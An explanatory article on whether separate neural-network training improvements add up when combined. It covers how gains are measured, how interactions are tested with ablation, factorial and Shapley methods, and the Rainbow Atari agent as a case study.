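# Whether separate improvements to neural network training add up when combined

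## What a training improvement is and how its gain is measured

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which people train neural networks, large adjustable mathematical functions, on examples. Its progress comes partly from faster hardware and more data, and partly from many small changes to how people build and train the networks. Such a change is a training improvement if it gives better results for the same resources, or the same results for fewer. Researchers usually test each change alone, but people who train networks for use adopt many at once. Separate tests don't establish what the changes achieve together, so since 2017 researchers have tested combinations on game-playing agents, image classifiers and language models.

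### How training works

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of probabilities for what the photograph shows. It does this through layers of simple units. The network's parameters are the numbers that set how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) compares parameters to knobs that change the program's behaviour when turned. Large networks have billions of parameters. These start with random values, so the network's outputs are useless at first.

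The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct answers, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, so moving the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss.

Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, works through one such step by hand on a network with four parameters. The input is 1 and the correct output is 0. The first layer multiplies the input by 1 and adds 0.5, and the second multiplies the result by −2 and adds 1. The output is therefore −2, and the loss, half the squared error, is 2. The gradients for the four parameters, in the same order, are 4, 4, −3 and −2. Multiplying each gradient by 0.05 and subtracting it from its parameter gives new values of 0.8, 0.3, −1.85 and 1.1.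 The network's output is then −0.935, and the loss drops to 0.437.

The factor of 0.05 is the learning rate, η, which sets the size of the step. The same notes show how much depends on it, using a parabolic loss for which each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − 6η. At a rate of 0.1, each step shrinks the distance to 40 per cent of its previous value. Above one third, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started, so the loss grows without limit. A very small rate avoids this but wastes computation.

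Using every training example for each step would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives figures for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, trained on the 1.28 million labelled photographs in ImageNet. Ninety passes through the photographs (called epochs) in batches of 256 take 450,000 steps. The same number of steps using all the photographs each time would take 5,000 times as much computation. Each step therefore uses a small random batch of examples to estimate the gradient. The estimate is rough, which matters late in training, when a constant learning rate leaves the parameters jittering around a good setting. Lowering the rate reduces the jitter, so most training runs follow a schedule, a plan for changing the learning rate as training proceeds.

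The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters. The simplest one subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, as in the example above. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and of their squares, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly towards zero at every step. Weight decay guards against overfitting, which is when a network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

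Researchers keep some examples out of training to test how well a network handles new ones. These examples form the validation set, and the network's average prediction error on them is the validation loss, where lower is better. Validation loss is a better guide than training loss because a network has to work on examples it wasn't trained on.

### Which changes count, and against what

An architecture change alters the network. ResNet-50 has layers that halve the width and height of the image as it passes through, and in the original design some of them skip three-quarters of the values they receive. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes moving the halving to a neighbouring layer whose filter covers a wider area, so that no value goes unused. Changing the optimizer, for example from AdamW to Muon, leaves the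 network as it is. Muon is a newer optimizer that computes the update for a layer's whole weight matrix together.

Data augmentation varies the training examples. A program crops each photograph at random and mirrors about half of them, so the network learns to recognize a cat whichever way it faces. Regularization covers measures against overfitting, including weight decay and label smoothing. An image classifier normally trains towards a target of 100 per cent for the correct label and zero for the rest. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label to, for instance, 90 per cent and spreads the remainder over the other labels, which discourages extreme confidence.

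For schedules, the older habit with ResNet was to divide the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Cosine decay replaces these jumps with a smooth curve:

$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\eta$$

Here η is the initial rate, *t* is the number of steps so far and *T* is the total number of steps. The rate falls to about 85 per cent of its initial value a quarter of the way through, to half at the midpoint and to zero at the end.

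Some improvements don't fit clearly into one category. Batch normalization, for example, rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread over the current batch. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) ask in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* whether it belongs to the model or to the training algorithm. The answer hardly matters to someone assembling a system, because both kinds of change go into the same training run.

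A recipe is the full set of choices behind such a run. The ResNet-50 recipe that He and colleagues start from uses random crops, mirroring and colour shifts for the images, an optimizer with momentum (which carries over part of the previous update), 120 epochs, batches of 256, and a learning rate of 0.1 that falls tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90. They use this recipe as the baseline, the model and training procedure against which they compare a change. The learning rate, batch size and strength of weight decay are hyperparameters, settings that people choose before training starts. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the best.

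The same training recipe produces a slightly different network, and so a different result, when the random seed changes. The seed is the number that determines a run's random choices, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for two different lengths of time, with 20 seeds for each. The median error rates for the two lengths differed by about 0.1 percentage points, while individual runs ranged from 22.4 to 23.0 per cent. A gain of 0.3 points from a single pair of runs could therefore be due to the choice of seeds.

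### Three yardsticks

Researchers usually measure image classifiers by accuracy, the share of validation images for which the network's first guess is right, and state gains in percentage points. A one-point rise from 75 to 76 per cent removes 4 per cent of the errors, while a one-point rise from 95 to 96 per cent removes 20 per cent. Equal gains in points are therefore not equally hard to achieve, and comparing gains across different tests is even less reliable.

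Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their loss depends on the probability they gave to the token that came next. The usual unit of loss is the nat, which comes from the natural logarithm. A model that gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent (1/*e*) has a loss of one nat, and a perfect prediction has a loss of zero. An average loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 per cent. Differences between recipes are often a few hundredths of a nat. A drop of 0.02 nats multiplies the typical probability of the correct token by about 1.02. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into the same tokens.

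The remaining method fixes the result and measures how much training it takes to get there. Dahl and colleagues show that when error is plotted against time, the curves of two runs often cross several times, so which run is faster depends on where one stops. They therefore built AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms that sets a target in advance and times how long each run takes to reach it. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, in which a ResNet-50 run succeeds when its error on validation images falls to about 22.6 per cent within the time allowed.

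The amount of training can be measured in hours on specified hardware, training steps, or arithmetic operations, known as compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats compute as proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps. The three measures can rank methods differently. An optimizer may need fewer steps but finish later because each step takes longer, so Kasimbeg and colleagues score their entrants separately by elapsed time and by steps.

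### Compute-equivalent gain

A reduction of 0.05 nats and a rise of one percentage point cannot be compared directly. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting both into compute. They were concerned with techniques applied to a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser, but the idea also applies to training itself. The compute-equivalent gain of a change is the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. Suppose a baseline needs 1,000 hours on a certain machine to reach a validation loss of 3 nats, and the same model with one change reaches it in 500 hours, doing half the arithmetic. The gain is then 2. A gain of 1.25 saves a fifth of the computation.

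Davidson and colleagues instead calculate the gain from two training runs that use the same amount of compute, *C*, one for the baseline and one with the change. They then estimate *C′*, the larger amount of compute the baseline would have needed to match the improved result. The gain is *C′*/*C*. Every run should make the best use of its compute, since a badly proportioned baseline would make the change look better than it is. Estimating *C′* is difficult because it requires knowing how the baseline improves as compute grows. Where that improvement is slow, a small error in the measured loss becomes a large error in the gain.

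The gain from a change can vary with the amount of training compute, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *f*(*C*), where training with the new method on compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches training with the old method on compute *C*. If *f* varies with *C*, the change is scale-dependent, and a gain measured in a small experiment may be wrong for a large one.

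### Why separate tests leave the question open

The paper that introduces a training improvement is usually also the main evidence for it. Its authors choose the task and the baseline, and decide how thoroughly to tune that baseline, which Dahl and colleagues call a conflict of interest. They add that the comparison can be biased even when everyone acts in good faith. Researchers may settle on a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method without knowing how well it suits the old one, or they may search the wrong range of hyperparameters. When Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW for ResNet-50 over two reasonable-looking ranges, with 20 trials each, the typical best error was 23.3 per cent for the narrower range and 24.3 per cent for the wider. Many researchers would be glad to report a one-point improvement, and here it came from the search range alone.

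Kasimbeg and colleagues still find that much of the literature on new optimizers suffers from weak baselines, too few test tasks and incompletely described tuning. They also note that some optimizers and models were developed together, so neither has been shown to work well without the other.

More careful experiments would make each reported gain more trustworthy, but they still would not measure what a model builder wants to know, which is how much a change adds to a recipe that already contains the others. Even if twenty papers each found a real gain using many seeds and a well-tuned baseline, their baselines would differ, and each would probably lack most of the other nineteen changes. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) starts from this problem.

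The builder who adopts all twenty changes may find that each contributes about as much as its paper reported, so the gains add up. Or several of the changes may fix the same problem, so that once one has fixed it, the others add little and the total gain is less than the sum of the reported gains. Some changes may also interfere with each other, so that one that helped on its own makes the combined recipe worse.

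## What it means for gains to add, overlap or conflict, and how to test it

Four training runs are enough to test whether the gains from two changes, A and B, add up. One run uses the baseline, one adds A, one adds B, and one adds both. Let *f* stand for the score of a run, on a scale where higher is better. The interaction of A and B is

$$I = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{none})$$

The interaction between A and B is what B adds to a recipe that already contains A, *f*(AB) − *f*(A), minus what B adds to the baseline, *f*(B) − *f*(none). Swapping A and B gives the same value, so A changes what B adds by the same amount as B changes what A adds.

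Suppose an image classifier scores 70 per cent with the baseline recipe, 72 with improvement A and 73 with improvement B. A alone gains 2 points and B alone gains 3, so if the gains add, the classifier would score 75 with both.

| Joint score | Joint gain | Interaction | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 6 | +1 | The changes help each other |
| 75 | 5 | 0 | The gains add |
| 74 | 4 | −1 | Overlap |
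| 71 | 1 | −4 | Conflict |

Changes that overlap can still be worth combining. At a joint score of 74, A adds one point to a recipe that contains B, and B adds two points to a recipe that contains A. At exactly 73, the better of the two single scores, A adds nothing once B is present. Below 73, the changes conflict. At 71, for example, the pair still beats the baseline, but someone who already uses B loses two points by adding A.

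Lower loss is better, so if researchers put losses straight into the formula, a positive interaction means that the pair does worse than it would if the separate gains added up.

An interaction is harder to measure than a gain because it combines the random variation of four runs instead of two. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the standard deviation is about 0.21 points for a standalone gain measured from one pair of runs and 0.30 for an interaction measured from four runs. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the gain takes four times as many runs, because it requires twice as many configurations and twice as many seeds for each. A small experiment that finds no interaction may therefore have been too small to detect one. Poor tuning can also distort the result. If the learning rate suits the baseline but not the joint recipe, the joint score comes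 out too low and the changes appear to overlap more than they do.

### How the yardstick affects the answer

Some of a language model's loss comes from the unpredictability of text, and no training method can remove it. The rest, called the reducible loss, falls roughly as a power of compute. For a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated the unpredictable part at 1.9 nats and found that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093. Rounding the exponent to −0.1 simplifies the arithmetic in an example.

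Suppose the baseline's reducible loss is 1, and A and B each halve the compute needed for any given result. Together they quarter it, so the savings multiply. Halving the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the compute, which multiplies the reducible loss by 2 to the power −0.1, or 0.9330. Adding A therefore lowers the loss by 0.0670, to 0.9330. Adding B afterwards lowers it by only 0.0625, to 0.8706. B appears to have diminishing returns when measured by loss, though it reduces the compute needed by the same factor as it would alone.

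If A leaves a fraction *a* of the reducible loss and B leaves a fraction *b*, and neither alters the other's fraction, the pair leaves *ab*. Together they cut the loss by (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) less than the sum of their separate cuts, a shortfall of 0.0045 in this example. Most experiments cannot detect the shortfall from two small improvements, but it grows as more are added. Ten twofold savings cut compute by a factor of 1,024 and halve the reducible loss, although their separate cuts add up to 0.67. The tenth lowers the loss by 0.036, about half as much as the first.

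Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so the test is whether the joint gain equals the product of the separate gains. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the interaction formula applies as before.

Accuracy has a similar problem because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If the baseline scores 80 and A and B each remove half of the remaining errors, either one alone gives 90 and both together give 95. The combined gain is 15 points, less than the 20 obtained by adding the separate gains, even though each change still halves the errors. Psychologists meet the same difficulty when they analyse probabilities. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of how repetition makes statements seem truer, notes that two factors can be additive on one scale and interact on another.

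Some interactions remain however the results are rescaled. A second psychology paper, *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, states that a rescaling that keeps results in the same order can remove an interaction unless the interaction reverses that order. In the toy table, the overlap disappears on a scale that stretches the top end so that the step from 73 to 74 counts as much as the step from 70 to 72. Compressing the top end removes the interaction when the joint score is 76. No such rescaling can remove the interaction when the joint score is 71, because A improves the baseline but worsens a recipe that contains B. Rescaling can't remove complete redundancy either. If A and B together score exactly what B scores alone, A adds nothing to B on any scale.

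A report of partial overlap should therefore name the scale used to measure the gains, but a report of conflict or complete redundancy doesn't need to. Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results, because afterward they can often find one that makes two gains look additive. Finding such a scale is harder with many changes, because it has to fit all the combinations at once. For someone paying for training, compute is usually the natural choice.

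### Standalone tests and stepwise addition

Testing every combination of two changes takes four runs, and each further change doubles that number. Most researchers use designs in which the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of changes, *k*. The run counts in the table are for one run per configuration.

| Design | Runs | Runs for ten changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone tests | *k* + 1 | 11 | The effect of each change on the baseline |
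| Stepwise addition | *k* + 1 | 11 | The effect of each change on top of those added earlier |
| Leave-one-out ablation | *k* + 1 | 11 | The effect of each change on the full recipe |
| Full factorial experiment | 2ᵏ | 1,024 | The result of every combination |

Standalone tests can count the same gain twice. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) studies the same problem in finance, where analysts want to know which features of an investment process produced its results. In the paper's simplest example, either of two features alone raises the score from 0 to 1, and using both also gives 1. Standalone tests credit each feature with a gain of 1, for a total of 2, although the actual gain from using both is 1.

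Tests that add one change to a baseline can also miss a valuable change. Moehle and colleagues examine several features of a portfolio, including a limit on risk. Adding the limit to a portfolio that already has low risk changes nothing, so the test shows no benefit, although the limit matters a great deal once other features raise the risk. Similarly, a measure against overfitting could have no effect on a small network but a large effect once another change makes the network bigger.

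Running the full recipe as well shows whether the standalone gains add up to the joint gain. This is enough for two changes, but with more than two it gives only the net effect, and overlap between one pair can cancel out the extra gain from another pair that help each other.

In stepwise addition, each run keeps the changes from the run before and adds one more. The increments always sum to the total gain, even if the changes overlap heavily, because each starts where the last one ended. Readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the gains are additive. The order can change how much of the gain is credited to each change. With a joint score of 74 in the toy example, adding A first credits each change with 2 points, while adding B first credits B with 3 and A with 1. If two changes are completely redundant, whichever comes first gets all the credit. A stepwise table reports only one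 order, and ten changes can be added in 3,628,800 orders.

Greedy search is a form of stepwise addition that discards any change that doesn't improve the current best recipe. It misses changes that work only as a pair, because it tests each one without the other and discards both when neither improves the recipe.

### Leave-one-out ablation

Leave-one-out ablation starts from the full recipe and retrains it once for each change, with that change removed. It is the right test for deciding whether a particular part of a finished recipe is worth keeping. The method has become standard enough that the AI system for automating research described in *NanoResearch* (2026) stores it as a rule for designing experiments. The rule is to remove exactly one component at a time and keep the data, optimizer and schedule fixed, because combining several changes in one ablation would make it impossible to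 attribute the result.

Removing one component at a time keeps each comparison clean, but it can't reveal redundancy. Suppose the baseline scores 70, and adding A, B or both raises the score to 75. Removing either A or B from the full recipe leaves the score at 75, so each looks worthless. Anyone who therefore drops both loses all five points.

The sum of the leave-one-out losses contains more information than the individual figures. Removing A costs *f*(AB) − *f*(B), and removing B costs *f*(AB) − *f*(A). Together the losses come to

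$$2f(AB) - f(A) - f(B)$$

If scores are measured from the baseline, so that *f*(none) = 0, the joint gain is *f*(AB). The sum of the leave-one-out losses minus the joint gain is *f*(AB) − *f*(A) − *f*(B), which is the interaction. The losses therefore sum to more than the joint gain exactly when the changes help each other.

Standalone gains work the other way round. Their sum, *f*(A) + *f*(B), exceeds the joint gain by −*I*, so it is too large when the changes overlap. The toy example gives these figures, in points:

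| Joint score | Sum of standalone gains | Joint gain | Sum of leave-one-out losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 74 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 71 | 5 | 1 | −3 |

When the individual effects add up to more than the total, the changes overlap if the effects were measured by adding each change to a baseline, but depend on one another if the effects were measured by removing each change from the full recipe. In the extreme case of dependence, neither change does anything alone. For example, suppose the baseline scores 70, A and B each score 70 alone, and the two together score 75. Removing either change from the pair then lowers the score by five points, so the two losses sum to ten points, twice the joint gain.

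Gundlach and colleagues illustrate such dependence with a car engine. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the modern car doesn't suit it. Someone who replaced a modern car's parts with old ones, one at a time, would therefore overestimate how much each modern part contributed.

An experiment with satellite images shows the opposite pattern. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) trained a network to label each part of an image as road, river, forest or another type of land. They scored it from 0 to 1 by how closely the predicted areas matched the true ones. Four changes together raised the score from 0.4657 to 0.5582, a gain of 0.0925. Removing only the added path for fine image detail lowered the score by 0.0133, and removing only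 the sampler that favoured rare types of land lowered it by 0.0073. The other two changes were both to the loss function, and removing them one at a time lowered the score by 0.0060 and 0.0018. The four drops sum to 0.0284, less than a third of the joint gain. Parajuli and colleagues conclude that the changes have overlapping effects, so the others compensate when one is missing.

Overlap is the natural reading of the gap, which is far larger than the differences of less than about 0.005 that they consider unreliable. But they used one seed and one data split, and they never trained their own model with all four changes switched off. The starting score of 0.4657 comes from the original network they built on. If the two training setups differed in anything besides the four changes, part of the gap comes from that difference and not from overlap.

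The derivation above is exact for two changes. With more changes, the sum of the leave-one-out losses combines all the interactions, which may have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose A and B overlap by one point while C and D help each other by one point. The leave-one-out losses then sum to exactly the joint gain, as they would if all four gains were additive. Interactions among three or more changes complicate the sum further. A match between the sum and the joint gain therefore doesn't rule out interactions, although a large mismatch proves that they exist.

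Researchers also use "ablation" to mean disabling part of a trained network and testing what remains. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) reports that, for some sequence-labeling networks, the effect of disabling a component after training differed by roughly a factor of ten from the effect of retraining without it. Anyone choosing a training recipe needs to know the effect after retraining, because a network can learn to do without a component while it trains.

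### Factorial experiments

A factorial experiment switches several changes on and off in many combinations. The experimenter estimates the average effect of one change by comparing the mean score of all runs that include it with the mean of all runs that don't, so every run helps measure every change.

A factorial experiment can measure several changes in the same number of runs needed to measure one. Daniel, in *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research*, considers an effect as large as the standard deviation between repeated runs. Measuring it to within half its size, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 64 runs, half with the change and half without. The same 64 runs could cover every combination of six changes and measure the effect of each just as precisely.

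A change's average effect can differ from its standalone gain because the average also includes its effect when combined with other changes. In Sengupta's experiment with five language-model changes, one change improved the baseline but added almost nothing on average.

With more than six or seven changes, even a well-funded laboratory will want to run only some of the combinations. Box and Hunter (1961) set out a general theory of these fractional designs for variables with two versions, such as the presence or absence of a change. Fractional designs can cause aliasing, where two different effects produce the same pattern of results, so the experiment measures only their sum or difference.

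Daniel's smallest example has three changes and uses four of the eight combinations: the baseline, AB, AC and BC. Each change is present in two runs and absent from two, which looks fair. The estimated effect of A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(AB) + f(AC) - f(BC) - f(\text{none})\right]$$

Now suppose that A does nothing, while B and C are redundant, so that the score is 70 without them and 72 with either or both. The baseline run scores 70 and the other three score 72. The formula gives A an effect of (72 + 72 − 72 − 70)/2, or one point, the same as it gives B and C. One point is the correct average for B and C, since each adds two points without the other and nothing with it, but A's true effect is zero.

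A's apparent gain comes from the overlap between B and C. In these four runs, A is present when exactly one of B and C is present, and absent when both or neither are, so the experimenter cannot separate A's effect from the effect of that overlap. Repeating the runs with new seeds reduces the noise in the estimate but does not correct this error. The other four combinations, A, B, C and ABC, have the same problem with the sign reversed and give A an apparent effect of −1. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct value of zero, but this requires running all eight combinations.

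*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, explains that anyone using the four-run design must assume that interactions are small compared with the effects of single changes. In a study of whether gains add, that would mean assuming the answer to the question being tested.

Testing a larger fraction of the combinations weakens the assumption. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a test of four components that help an AI agent set up scientific software, using eight of the 16 combinations. This design separates each component's effect from the interactions between pairs, but it doesn't separate those interactions from one another. The combination that the results predicted would be best wasn't among the original eight, so the experimenters ran it too. Such a run adds little work and tests the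 prediction directly.

Separating the interaction between each pair of changes from that of every other pair takes more runs. By Daniel's count, five changes need 16 runs, eight need 64, ten need 128 and fifteen need 256. Testing all combinations of fifteen changes would take 32,768. The smaller designs still can't separate pair interactions from interactions among three or more changes, so they rely on the latter being small. They also depend on balance, which Daniel warns is destroyed if a combination cannot run. In deep learning, such a combination could include incompatible layers or make the loss grow without limit.

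### Sharing the credit

People often want a single figure for each change that doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. One way to get it is to work out the stepwise gains for every possible order and average them. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that asks how partners should divide what they earn together. For two changes, A's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(A) - f(\text{none})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(AB) - f(B)\right]$$

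With two changes, each one's share is halfway between its standalone gain and its leave-one-out loss. In the toy example with a joint score of 74, A receives 1.5 points and B receives 2.5, which sum to the joint gain of 4. Two redundant changes split the credit equally. Moehle and colleagues recommend this method because it is the only one that meets four conditions together: the shares and the baseline sum to the actual score, the baseline is credited with the score it achieves alone, identical changes get identical shares, and a change's share never falls when its contribution rises or stays the same in every combination.

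They also compared the methods on a simulated share portfolio with seven features. Standalone tests mostly overstated the features' value and leave-one-out tests mostly understated it, which is the pattern that overlap produces. *ModelLens* (2026) reports a similar finding for a system that recommends AI models for a given task. The system uses each model's name and a written description, and either is valuable without the other. Leave-one-out tests obscured this, and the researchers found it only when they compared those results with Shapley values.

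The exact Shapley calculation needs all 2ᵏ combinations, which Moehle and colleagues consider impractical beyond about ten features. Three components require only eight configurations, and *SaSi* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide credit among the three components of a system that finds particles in microscope images. For larger numbers, experimenters can average over a random sample of orders. With 20 changes, 50 random orders would still take up to 952 training runs, compared with about a million for the exact calculation. *Concorde* (2025) sampled 200 orders in an analysis of computer processors and needed about 143 million evaluations, which was feasible only because a fast predictive model supplied each one.

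Shapley values divide the credit for a joint gain, but they don't show whether the gains add. For example, a baseline might score 70, and 75 with improvements A and B combined. If A and B each score 72.5 alone, their gains are additive. If each scores 75 alone, they are redundant, and a builder can drop either one without lowering the score. If each scores 70 alone, neither helps without the other. The Shapley values are 2.5 points each in all three cases. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies the method to hyperparameters by comparing a tuned setting with a default one, therefore computes interactions as well as Shapley values.

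## Improvements that fix different faults: the Rainbow game-playing agent

Training improvements seem most likely to add up when they fix different faults. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues tested this in *Rainbow* (2017) on DQN, a program that learns to play Atari video games. They picked six published extensions of DQN that each addressed a different weakness, combined them in one agent, called Rainbow, and then removed them one at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Rainbow as a diagnosis of DQN's faults, with a fix for each.

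### How DQN learns

DQN (deep Q-network) is a reinforcement learning method. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards because nobody tells it the correct action. In an Atari game, it earns rewards by scoring points. The agent tries to maximize its return, the sum of its future rewards, with later ones counting for less. DQN multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.99 for each step of delay.

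DQN's neural network receives the last four screen images and outputs a value for each possible action. Each value is an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action now and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

To train the network, DQN needs a target for each value. It builds the target from the reward *r* and the network's own estimates for the next state of the game, *s′*:

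$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

If the agent earns one point and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, the target is 10.9. If the network predicted 9, the error is 1.9, and training reduces the square of that error. This procedure is circular because the targets depend on the network's own estimates, but two devices keep it fairly stable. The agent stores its last million steps in a replay buffer and trains on random batches from it. DQN also takes the estimates in the target from a target network, a copy of the main network that it updates only occasionally.

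### Six faults and six repairs

Taking the maximum in the target causes overestimation. If three actions are each worth 10 and the network estimates them at 8, 10 and 12, the estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 12, and the excess spreads to the states that lead to this one. Double Q-learning uses the main network to choose the action and the target network to value it, so an action that the main network overestimates doesn't automatically get an inflated value.

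DQN draws steps from the replay buffer with equal probability, including steps it already predicts well. Prioritized replay draws each step with a probability proportional to its last error raised to a power ω. With ω at 0.5, a step with four times the error comes up twice as often.

A reward in DQN directly changes only the value of the action that earned it, and earlier actions get their share of the credit through many further updates. Multi-step targets speed this up by adding the rewards of *n* steps before turning to an estimate:

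$$y^{(n)} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_n, a')$$

In many situations the choice of action hardly matters, yet DQN has to learn a separate value for every action. A dueling network splits its last layers into two streams. One estimates how good the situation is, and the other estimates how much better or worse each action is than average. The network adds the two estimates to get the value of each action.

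DQN also learns only the average return of each action, so it gives the same value to an action that brings 0 or 10 with equal probability and one that always brings 5. Distributional learning instead predicts a probability for each of 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10.

The last fault is poor exploration. Occasional random moves almost never produce the long sequence of actions that earns the first reward in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge. Noisy layers add noise to the network's parameters, and training adjusts the amount. The agent can then explore a lot in some situations and little in others.

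### Fitting the repairs together

Several of these extensions change the same target or the same layers, so combining them took design work. Prioritized replay ranked steps by a single error, which the agent no longer minimized once distributional learning replaced it with a difference between two probability distributions. Hessel and colleagues therefore ranked steps by Rainbow's own loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. They suggest that this may also work better in games of chance, because the loss can keep falling while the outcomes stay unpredictable. To make the dueling network predict distributions, they gave its streams an output for each of the 51 possible returns. When they used noisy layers, they switched off the random moves.

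The Rainbow team also retuned the settings. They could not search over all of them together, so they started from the published values and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand. They replaced DQN's RMSprop optimizer with Adam and used a quarter of DQN's learning rate, after also trying a half and a sixth. For multi-step targets they compared one, three and five steps. Three and five both did well early on, but three gave the best results by the end. Rainbow's results therefore come from six extensions that experts adapted to one another, and the same six might have done worse if combined in their published form.

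### Adding up the single gains

Hessel and colleagues trained Rainbow on 57 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. Training on each game took 200 million frames, or about ten days on one graphics processor (GPU). They rescaled the scores so that 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a human expert. They then took the median over the games, because a few games with very high scores dominate the mean. The final tests began either after a random number of idle moves or from positions that human experts had reached.

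| Agent | Compared with | Median, idle starts (%) | Gain | Median, human starts (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | | 79 | | 68 | |
| Double Q-learning | DQN | 117 | 38 | 110 | 42 |
| Double plus prioritized replay | Double | 140 | 23 | 128 | 18 |
| Double plus dueling network | Double | 151 | 34 | 117 | 7 |
| Noisy layers | DQN | 118 | 39 | 102 | 34 |
| Distributional learning | DQN | 164 | 85 | 125 | 57 |
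| Rainbow | DQN | 223 | 144 | 153 | 85 |

With idle starts, the five separate gains total 219 points. Added to DQN's 79 per cent, they would give 298 per cent, even without multi-step targets, which have no row of their own. Rainbow reached 223 per cent, a gain of 144 points, which is about two-thirds of the separate gains combined. With human starts, the share was just over half.

This is weak evidence of overlap, because gains in a median don't necessarily add up even when the changes don't interfere with each other. For example, if three games have scores of 70, 80 and 200, the median is 80. One change raises the second game's score to 180, which raises the median to 180. Another change instead raises the first game's score to 170, which raises the median to 170. With both changes, the scores are 170, 180 and 200, and the median is 180. The changes affect different games, yet they raise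 the median by 100 and 90 separately and by only 100 together.

The scores also come from different implementations. Hessel and colleagues took the scores for DQN, double Q-learning, prioritized replay and dueling networks from earlier papers, and ran the noisy, distributional and Rainbow agents themselves. Rainbow's new optimizer and settings may have contributed part of its 144-point gain. If so, the six extensions contributed less than that, and their gains overlap more than they appear to in the table.

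The combination looks better when judged by learning speed. Rainbow matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames, 3.5 per cent of a full run, and passed the best result of every other agent within 44 million. Time per frame differed by less than 20 per cent between Rainbow and its variants, so the extensions sped up learning while adding little time per frame.

### Removing one change at a time

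Hessel and colleagues ran a leave-one-out ablation on all 57 games, removing one component at a time from the full agent, which avoids mixing implementations. Prioritized replay and multi-step targets mattered most. Removing either one sharply lowered the median score, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 games. Removing multi-step targets hurt final as well as early performance, which surprised the researchers because the method is known for fast learning.

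Removing distributional learning had the third-largest effect. The agent without it did just as well for the first 40 million frames, so an experiment that stopped there would have shown no benefit from it. The agent then fell behind, mainly in games where play was already near or above human level. Removing noisy layers lowered the median score somewhat, with large losses in several games and small gains in others.

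Removing either the dueling network or double Q-learning from Rainbow hardly changed its median score across games, because each helped in some games and hurt in others. Dueling seemed to help where the agent played well above human level and to hurt where it was still far below.

This ranking differs sharply from the one in the table. Prioritized replay made the smallest single gain with idle starts but was one of the two most important parts of the full agent. Double Q-learning added 38 points to plain DQN and almost nothing to Rainbow. Removing a part may do little harm if another part has the same effect, and Hessel and colleagues found a likely explanation of this kind for double Q-learning. Rainbow's distributions cover only returns between −10 and 10, but the actual returns were often above 10. Even without double Q-learning, the agent underestimated its returns. The limited range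 apparently lowered the estimates enough that double Q-learning had no overestimation to correct.

Distributional learning and double Q-learning were chosen for separate purposes, but they may have overlapped through a side effect of the cap on returns. Distributional learning is meant to enrich what the network predicts, and the cap is a detail of how its inventors implemented it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, double Q-learning may matter more with a wider range of returns, as Hessel and colleagues note.

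### Repeating the experiment on small games

Testing every combination of the six improvements would have settled much of this, but nobody did it because it would take too much computation. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimate that convincing evidence requires about 34,200 GPU-hours, based on 57 games with five runs per game and five days per run. That covers only one version of the agent, so testing all 64 on/off combinations would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 250 years on a single GPU.

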